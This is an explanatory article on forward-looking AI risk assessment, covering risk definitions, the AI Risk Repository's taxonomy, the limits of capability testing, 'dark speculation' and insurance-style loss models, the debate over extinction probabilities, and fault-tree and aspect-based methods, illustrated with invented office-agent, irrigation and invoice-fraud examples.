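# Forward-looking AI risk assessment: unlisted risks, future capabilities and who should assess them

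## What standard risk assessment assumes about AI

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an artificial intelligence system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers do it before they release a system, companies do it before they use one with customers, and regulators do it when they decide which systems need rules. Much of the procedure comes from older fields such as nuclear power and aviation. An assessor starts from a list of known dangers, tests the system for them, and decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Forward-looking assessors also look for risks that are not on the list and abilities that testing has not revealed, and they try to predict what AI systems will be able to do in about five years.

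*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard procedure into five stages. An organisation first plans by deciding what it will assess and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, evaluates the results against its limits, and reduces whatever exceeds them. Most of the AI standards built on this pattern were meant for narrow systems, which do one job. Planning begins with the system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

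### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. With AI, it may be an ability (writing working malicious code), a behaviour (inventing facts) or a way of using the system (screening job applicants). Harm is the damage, such as an injury or stolen savings. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs over a stated period or number of uses. Severity is the size of the damage, which has to be rated on some scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, for example, has 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It applies to one incident at a time, so it does not cover harm that builds up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

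The usual definition of risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the "combination" of the two, in nearly the same words as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product-safety standards. People often take "combination" to mean multiplication. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 then counts the same as a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 million, because both come to an expected loss of $1,000.

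Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Act's definition of risk leaves much open to interpretation. "Combination" need not mean multiplying probability by severity. "Probability" depends on which events are counted. A model that fails once in a million requests looks safe per request, but if people send it ten million requests a day, it fails about ten times a day. The European Commission has published no method for the calculation, although the Act requires some companies to assess their own systems. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever interpretation puts its product in a lower risk class.

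Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, had already called the multiplication misleading. They began by separating hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard; crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it in a liner is a small one, because the liner is a safeguard. Knowing about a danger is a safeguard too. They then defined a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

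*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

In an imaginary example, an AI office agent reads a company's incoming mail, looks up files and drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. An assessor writes down three scenarios for the coming year, with invented figures, and treats them as mutually exclusive.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
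|---|---|---|---|
| A reply misstates a price | 0.20 | $5,000 | 0.221 |
| A reply reveals one client's file to another | 0.02 | $100,000 | 0.021 |
| An outsider extracts the whole file store through the agent | 0.001 | $10 million | 0.001 |

The last column comes from adding the probabilities upward from the worst case. Plotting it against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. They held that the curve is the risk, whereas multiplying probabilities by losses gives only its average. The average here is $13,000 a year, and $10,000 of that comes from the bottom row, for which the assessor has the least evidence. If the true probability in that row is 0.005, the average becomes $53,000. Someone who saw only the average could not tell how much of it depended on one guess.

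Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics had said that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the frightening ones are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but noted that the same is true of any alternative to building reactors. They proposed adding a row for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. Assessors always have at least one piece of evidence about that row, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This is useful evidence for a reactor design that runs unchanged for decades, but much weaker evidence for an AI system whose model or tools changed last month. There are also formal arguments that no list of AI risks can ever be complete.

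### Lists of known risks

In practice, few assessors write their scenarios from scratch. Most start from a risk taxonomy, an organised list of the kinds of harm that AI might cause. So many of these exist that researchers at MIT and partner institutions set out to merge them into one database, the AI Risk Repository. When Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) first released *The AI Risk Repository*, it held 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The December 2025 version, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Patterns*, holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The latest update added about 200 of these, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

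The team found 17,288 records by searching a large index of academic papers and several preprint servers, following up citations and asking experts. Software that learned from the team's screening decisions ranked the records by relevance, and the researchers stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 more that experts suggested later. They copied out every category and sub-category of risk from each document and repeatedly revised an existing taxonomy until all the entries fit. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

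| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
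| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

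A second scheme in the repository classifies each risk by its cause. Decisions by AI systems account for 42 percent of the entries and decisions by people for 38 percent. About 62 percent of the entries concern harm after a system's release and 13 percent harm before it. This imbalance could lead assessors to pay too little attention to dangers that arise during development.

The repository is a far better checklist than any one of its sources. The average framework in it covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in 7 percent of the frameworks, and AI welfare appears in 3 percent. An assessor who uses a single published taxonomy will therefore probably miss most of the risks that other people have already described. But Slattery and colleagues recorded no likelihoods or severities, so the repository supplies only the first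 element of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. They also gathered risks only from existing frameworks in English, so the repository omits any risk that none of those frameworks named. An unlisted risk is one that appears in none of the taxonomies an assessor is using, and adding more taxonomies can reveal only those that someone else has listed.

### What tests measure

In the other half of the procedure, assessors examine the system, mostly by measuring its capabilities, or what it can do. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use them to compare models. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the system or bypass its safeguards. Expert tests examine one field in more depth. For instance, biologists may check whether a model helps people make a dangerous biological agent more than an ordinary internet search would.

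*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), written after a meeting of specialists at Oxford, reported that most risk measurement for advanced AI had so far consisted of capability tests. These tests are fairly simple to run and do not require the assessor to estimate likelihood and severity, which is harder. But their results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, too little computing time or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's full ability, and a latent capability is an ability that the system has but has not shown in testing.

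Capability is also easy to confuse with tendency and affordances. The model inside the office agent may be able to write a convincing false invoice. Whether it would do so, on request or unprompted, depends on its tendency, which is what a test that counts refusals measures. A model can refuse in every trial and still have the ability, which someone may later draw out with a cleverer prompt or further training. What the agent could do with the invoice depends on its affordances, meaning what its surroundings let it do. For example, it can't email the invoice without access to a mail account.

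Affordances belong to the system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and human supervisors. The distinction between model and system hardly mattered when each AI model did one job. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) argue in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that it matters a great deal for general-purpose models. If a model occasionally summarises documents wrongly, the risk is small when a reader wants the gist of a film review but serious when the document is a contract. Taxonomies give little help in working out which risks apply to a particular use, and benchmarks mostly don't account for the use.

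One approach is to assess the model, the use and the circumstances separately, so that a company can save money by keeping the model's results and examining only what has changed. This works for faults that stay with the model wherever it is used, such as inventing facts, but it is doubtful for capabilities. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, what a frontier model can do depends partly on prompting and on the tools around it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring, goes further. It treats risk as expected harm and concludes that risk is not a fixed property of a model in isolation, because it can change whenever the data, computing resources or deployment conditions do.

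### How the office agent outgrows its assessment

Standard assessment assumes that the list of hazards is complete enough and that the tests show what the system can do. Suppose that six months after the office agent's assessment, the company gives it new tools to run code, pay invoices and send mail without an employee's approval. Nobody has retrained the model, and its test scores are still on file.

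One Friday evening the agent queries an invoice from a supplier whose own AI agent handles its mail. The supplier's agent reissues the invoice. The company's agent mistakes it for a new one, pays it, notices a discrepancy in the totals and sends another query. By Monday it has paid the same bill forty times. The loss fits none of the three scenarios in the assessor's table, because it involved no attacker, leaked file or misstated price. It is a multi-agent risk, and an assessor would not have found it in most published frameworks.

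The company's tests were also inadequate. They accurately measured how well the agent drafted letters, but nobody checked whether the model could write working scripts. It always could, but it had no means of running them. Now it can run them and alter every customer record in a minute. The old rows of the table are out of date too, because the 0.20 for a misstated price was based on an employee reading each reply before it went out, and the company has removed that safeguard.

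A fresh assessment after each change would catch some of this. Caputo and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment from before a model's training until after its release. But repeated assessments can find only what the assessor's materials cover, so an assessor who used the same taxonomy and letter-drafting tests would pass the agent again.

### How far ahead to look

An assessment can look ahead over three distances. The shortest covers latent capability, which is what the present system could already do if someone elicited it well. The agent's unused skill with scripts was an example. Because the system already exists, assessors can run experiments on it, and when they miss something, their methods or budget are to blame.

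The same model may later be given better tools or additional training. A developer can build and test some of these combinations in advance, but not all of them, because customers and outside programmers will keep connecting the model to new tools for as long as they use it, including some that do not exist yet.

The longest distance covers successor models over the five-year window, the period of about five years over which assessors project capabilities and risks. Assessors can't test models that haven't been trained yet, so they have to rely on indirect evidence from trends in past performance, expert judgment or scenarios, and the uncertainty is far larger. A company deciding whether to release a finished product may reasonably give this distance little weight.

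Governments and infrastructure operators can't wait for a model to be tested before they prepare for it, because their preparations take years. European lawmakers spent years on the AI Act before adopting it in June 2024, and Gasiola and colleagues, writing in 2026, still described its full application as in the future. A hospital group or an electricity network may keep the same control software for a decade, and stockpiling medicines requires factories and contracts to be in place before an emergency. If a ministry waits for test results on a model that worries it, the results arrive when the model is nearly ready for release, and any law or defence begun then will face a later model than the one it was designed for.

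## Arguments about risks that cannot be listed in advance

A government preparing for future AI models has to decide how much to spend on dangers that nobody has described yet. Some researchers want to imagine as many catastrophes as possible and estimate the probability of each. Others think these estimates are guesses that policymakers should ignore.

### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown events

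A roulette player knows every possible outcome and the odds of each. A car insurer can estimate the odds of a crash from how often similar drivers have crashed in the past. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished such cases from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't work out their odds. For example, nobody can calculate the chance of a war between two particular countries in the next decade. In 2020 the economists John Kay and Mervyn King wrote about "radical uncertainty", in which people can't even list all the events that matter.

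*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced AI brings radical uncertainty, unlike a new medicine. If a drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it does to a patient, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems behind that knowledge.

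To give an event a probability, people have to be able to say what would count as its happening. They also need to know whether it overlaps with other events, because probabilities add up only when the events exclude one another. Suppose an assessor gives a 1 percent chance to "a blackout caused by AI" and another 1 percent to "an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure". If the two can't happen together, the chance of at least one is 2 percent. If every such blackout would come from such an attack, it is 1 percent. Without fuller descriptions, nobody can tell which figure is right. (Some probability theorists start from weaker assumptions, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.)

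Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other" scenarios does not fully avoid the difficulty. "Anything not listed above" describes an event, but the row needs a loss as well as a probability, and one cannot tell from that description whether the loss would be a thousand dollars or a trillion.

The risk assessment methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and aircraft have a similar gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods work when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended setting. The paper, which followed a workshop with 22 experts, also reported that researchers had few ways of putting probabilities on AI catastrophes. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers, but there is no consensus on what that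 is.

Some risks that seem unknowable are unknown only to the assessor. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes "unknown unknowns", which nobody has had any sign of, from "unknown knowns", which specialists in other fields have documented but AI testers overlook. A structured search can find many of the latter, but few developers have committed to doing one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on their commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Nine scored zero and the other three scored at most 10 percent. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may be doing more in practice.

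### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose to reduce the unknown part by systematically inventing catastrophes and then pricing them. They sort catastrophes into three classes: those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An event can move from the unimagined class to the imagined or observed class, or from imagined to observed, but never back. People imagined powered flight, for example, long before anyone saw it. Given unlimited time, every possible catastrophe would eventually be observed, but societies would have to suffer each one to learn about it. Speculation is meant to identify catastrophes sooner and with less harm.

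It also counters what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen. A town makes this mistake if it builds its flood wall only as high as its worst recorded flood.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*(*t*)

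Here *t* is the time in years, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to that time, *Zᵢ* is the loss from the *i*th catastrophe, and *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*. Catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, and the time since the last one doesn't affect when the next one comes. Each loss is drawn independently from the same distribution *G*, which has mean ξ. The expected loss per year is therefore λ × ξ.

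An analyst who has watched for *T* years and seen *N* catastrophes estimates the yearly rate λ as *N*/*T* and the mean loss per catastrophe ξ as the average loss so far. The variance of the estimated rate is λ/*T*, so two catastrophes in twenty years give a rate of 0.1 a year with a standard error of about 0.07. If the analyst has seen no catastrophes of a given kind, the estimated rate is zero and there are no losses from which to estimate ξ.

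The following figures are invented.

| Class of event | Rate per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Imagined | 0.02 | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Not yet imagined | 0.005 | $1,000 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | | | $6.1 billion |

An analyst who relied only on past records would estimate the yearly loss at $0.1 billion, which is under 2 percent of the true total. More years of records might not help much. At these rates, there is a 61 percent chance that no event from the second or third row will occur in twenty years, in which case the analyst's forecasts would look accurate the whole time.

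Adding the imagined events raises the estimate to $1.1 billion, or 18 percent of the total. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for analysts who think of some of these events without any formal process. If such an analyst notices each imagined risk with probability π, the estimate falls short by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is $0.7 billion a year here when π is 0.3.

The result depends heavily on the third row, which nobody could fill in for a real technology. If unimagined events were ten times rarer, they would cost $0.5 billion a year and history would account for about 6 percent of the total. The example shows only that a technology can have a clean record and still carry a very large risk.

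### One group writes and another prices

In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including the people and AI systems involved, what each does and in what order. It passes the story to a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost, and also revise their estimates for real catastrophes as news comes in. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story and starts on another story, for as long as another round seems worth the cost.

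Carpenter and colleagues want the writers kept apart from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing will struggle to conclude that it will almost certainly never happen. A useful story contains at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, which gives someone a defence to work on.

The model for this is an exercise that the American government already runs. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, so it wants to know what an attack might cost. In 2025, it would have paid 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible once losses across the industry had passed $200 million. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) explains that insurers receive a new scenario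 every year, which all but the small ones must answer. The scenario gives the place and time of an attack that has never happened, with a map of the affected area. Each insurer works out what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that the department uses the answers to project what the programme might have to pay.

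The exercise is a good precedent for pricing a disaster that has not happened, but a weaker one for estimating its probability, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses. They can also look up every policy they have sold in a district. An underwriter pricing an AI catastrophe would often have neither such a list nor a later event that could reveal a bad estimate.

### Harms that build up without a single cause

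Carpenter and colleagues' full model includes both sudden losses and a slow-moving part, which consists of a steady trend and small random fluctuations. They deliberately leave the slow-moving part out of the speculation exercise. This matters because some of the most serious harms from AI might arrive gradually.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent though contested account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the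 war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect if it helped countries track one another's missile submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might then strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested asking whether the risk would be much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, the cause is probably structural. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than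 its competitors. At the time, their chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied similar reasoning to the worst outcomes, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most writers have imagined a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an AI far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh added an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses interact over the years and weaken institutions, until a modest shock that a healthier society would have withstood causes a collapse.

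A made-up case shows why the compound Poisson model handles this badly. A region's hospitals hand their scheduling and drug orders to AI systems. In the first year, a two-day failure costs only $1 million because nurses can go back to paper. By the tenth year, the staff who knew the paper system have left and the suppliers depend on the same software, so an identical failure costs $500 million. In the model, every loss comes from the same distribution, whatever happened before, so an assessor who averaged nine years of small losses would predict another small loss in the tenth.

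Carpenter and colleagues concede that real catastrophes cluster and spread, and they expect that a modified model could account for this. Such a model might work for the hospitals, but it would be less useful for a gradual loss of public trust, which has no specific date and no separate loss to record. Methods that work back from a bad outcome to its causes are also limited here. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that one such method, the fishbone diagram, is ill-suited to risks such as competitive dynamics, where causes act on one another.

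Claims about accumulative risk are also hard to test. Kasirzadeh relies on critical thresholds but leaves their values to other work, so assessors have no figure for judging whether a society is close to one. Her argument gives them good reason to monitor the condition of institutions, but little basis for predicting when those institutions will fail.

### The case for doing without the probabilities

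The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on human extinction from AI. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers partly do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. The third is personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the professional forecasters.

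A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. With a floor of ε = 0.01, the gap between their average logarithmic scores is of the order of ε², so detecting it takes of the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance between forecast and outcome, it takes of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. The logarithmic score also gives an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err on the high side.

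If someone considers the loss of all future generations almost infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes AI the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. They also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster's unexplained hunch is such a belief.

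Elaborate scenarios can make the problem worse. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, and detail makes it easier to picture. But each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. A story with five steps, each with an even chance given the ones before, has about a 3 percent chance of happening as told. Carpenter and colleagues accept that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble what they have already seen. If the underwriters are equally anxious, a single frightening story could push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a system. When Carpenter and colleagues add estimation errors to their model, they assume the errors average out to zero, but errors that come from favouring dramatic events would not.

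Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend measures that help whether the risk is large or small, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against known dangers. They argue that restricting access to powerful AI does not meet this standard, because it could concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single safeguard.

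*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that restrictions gain little time because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. It compares AI risks to internet worms, which once caused billions of dollars of damage. The response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, with no restrictions on access to computers. The paper acknowledges that this change was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. It also acknowledges that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government does not do well.

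### Which objections the replies meet

Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and make forecasters accountable, because other people can check who has been right about AI progress. This accountability works well for events that happen often enough to check. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they support forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects. But a good record on those forecasts does not show that a forecaster can also judge the chance of extinction.

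In the calculation that gave a hundred million forecasts, the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true odds below 1 percent, only about a thousand questions would be needed to separate them under the logarithmic score. A tournament could therefore expose people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but it could not show that their judgment carries over to AI.

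*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* responds to the complaint that there is no theory. Tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating each one, can reduce the uncertainty even without a record of past disasters. Critics can then see which step they dispute, and may be able to test it. This makes the overall estimate easier to explain, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but the estimate is still a guess if any step is guessed.

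Separating writers from underwriters addresses the problem of vivid stories if the underwriters really are calmer, but it adds no data. Carpenter and colleagues side with the critics on Pascal's wager. They write that a terrible imagined outcome should not by itself lead to the strictest regulation, and that any exercise that includes such an outcome should also consider how people would respond.

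A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay objected to its claim that restricting AI development would increase the risk, since nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a democracy, but it is a judgment about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it does not reduce the danger. Resilience is also a limited answer, because it suits harms that a society can recover from, which excludes extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most extreme scenarios are speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

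For other harms the two sides need much of the same work. A hospital can't prepare for the failure of its scheduling software until somebody has thought of it. Once the managers have a written scenario with an estimated loss, they can work out how likely the failure would have to be to justify a backup. If a backup costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $500 million loss, it pays for itself at any probability above 0.2 percent a year. The managers then only have to judge whether the chance is above that level, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

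## Structured hazard searches and quantitative risk models

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have long diagrammed the ways a system can fail and assigned a probability to each step. Researchers are now adapting these methods to AI to find hazards missing from existing lists and to estimate how much harm known hazards might do.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. Suppose a power plant's cooling pump stops if the pump breaks or its power fails, and the power fails only if the grid and the backup generator are both down. In this example, with invented figures, the pump breaks in 0.1 percent of years, the grid goes down in 10 percent, and the generator then fails to start 2 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities joined by "and" gives a power failure in 0.2 percent of years. Adding those joined by "or",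 which is roughly correct when the probabilities are small, shows that the pump stops in about 0.3 percent of years.

An event tree traces a fault forward to its possible outcomes. After the pump stops, operators open a valve by hand nine times out of ten. If they don't, an emergency tank supplies water 95 percent of the time. The core overheats only if the pump, the operators and the tank all fail, which has an annual probability of 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 1 in 67,000.

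The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. The approach became known as probabilistic risk assessment, and the aerospace and chemical industries developed it further.

Someone has to identify every failure in these trees in advance and, ideally, count how often it happens. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can split a power network into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates, but can't take a neural network apart in this way. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs. A language model's failures are also harder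 to count than those of a pump that stops when it breaks, because the model's mistakes can be part of a plausible answer.

The multiplication is also valid only if the failures have separate causes. If one flood can knock out both the grid and the generator, the 0.2 percent is far too low.

In 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from safety-critical industries and suggested how companies building very advanced AI could use them. Some are simple, such as checklists, taxonomies and the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. A bow-tie diagram puts an event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards in between. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts look for unsafe commands passing between parts of a system, even when no part has broken. In the fishbone method, a team writes a harm at the head of a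 fish-shaped diagram and adds possible causes as bones along the spine. This is a good way to get a group thinking, but it handles interacting causes poorly because each bone connects only to the spine.

### An irrigation assistant, step by step

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment designed a form of probabilistic risk assessment that starts from the properties of an AI system, which they call aspects, rather than from known failures. Assessors go through these aspects and ask what harm each could lead to.

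Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads weather forecasts and soil sensors and opens the irrigation valves on 4,000 farms in one valley. The farms share a water main with a nearby town. This example uses the published scales, but the figures for the valley are invented.

The assessors first record the version of the assistant, how much access they have to it, the period they are considering (here a year) and their assumptions, such as that the assistant can't control the town's own pumps. They also choose how thorough a protocol to use. The quickest protocols cover only broad groups of aspects, while the deepest also examine how aspects interact and how harm spreads through society.

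They then work through four categories of aspects. Capabilities include reasoning and autonomy. Domain knowledge covers risky fields such as software engineering and the life sciences. Affordances include tools, access rights, speed and scale. Impact domains are whatever could be harmed, from individuals to the natural world. Someone working from a list of threats might think of a hacker seizing the valves. An assessor considering speed and scale instead asks what could happen if this aspect were as high as plausible and everything else stayed the same, and so notices that the assistant could open all 4,000 valves in the same minute.

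For each aspect, the assessors consider harm from both incompetence and competence. An incompetent assistant might misread a sensor and flood a field. A competent one might correctly work out that the best time to water each farm is 2 a.m., when less water evaporates, and so water all of them at once. A test on any single farm would show a perfect result and miss this problem.

Next, the assessors trace the risk pathway forwards. The valves open together, pressure in the main falls, the town's treatment works shuts down to protect its equipment, and households lose their water. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 ways harm can spread or grow along a pathway. One is correlation, in which many copies of a system make the same decision and cause a problem that tests of one copy would miss.

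The assessors also work backwards from the harm. The town loses its water if the pressure collapses, and the pressure collapses if thousands of valves open together. The 2 a.m. schedule could cause that, but so would a software update that restarted every valve controller, which the assessors had missed in the forward search.

The assessors estimate the risk using six severity bands and nine likelihood bands. The lowest severity band starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and the next at 20 deaths or $200 million. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. For the 2 a.m. pathway, the assessors estimate a 20 percent chance that the farms all water together in a dry week, a 10 percent chance that this shuts the treatment works, and a 20 percent chance that the shutdown then costs at least $10 million. Multiplying these gives 0.4 percent. A published grid converts each pair of bands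 into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Pathway | Damage | Likelihood in a year | Likelihood band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farms water at 2 a.m. | $30 million | 0.4% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 |
| Update restarts all valves | $15 million | 2% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 |

The assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each figure. For both estimates here, they assume that the town has no reserve tank, so a reader who knows it has one can see which step to change. Team members estimate separately, then compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely. If they still disagree, they keep the highest well-argued estimate to avoid understating the risk.

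A spreadsheet then produces a report card showing the highest risk level for each group of aspects, which is 4 for affordances in this example. The card also sorts the scenarios under six kinds of large-scale breakdown, such as infrastructure failure. A separate grid counts the scenarios in each combination of bands. Readers need that grid because the report card shows the same highest level for a system with fifty scenarios at level 4 as for a system with one.

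An assessor can find the valve problem this way even if no taxonomy mentions it, because it follows from a property of the assistant. But someone still has to think of the consequences, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the spreadsheet's examples may narrow assessors' imagination. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Expert reviewers liked the two-way tracing and the record of assumptions. However, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and nobody had yet studied whether different teams using it would find the same hazards.

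### Estimating the yearly loss from misuse

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, models fewer pathways in more detail. One of its papers, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observes that AI researchers have often written scenarios and estimated probabilities in separate projects. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine the two. For misuse, they treat the yearly loss from one type of attack as the product of four factors:

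yearly loss = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

*N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each success. The factors are estimated first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers with it. In a hypothetical example, criminal gangs send false invoices to small companies.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
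|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Yearly loss | $2 million | $11.25 million |

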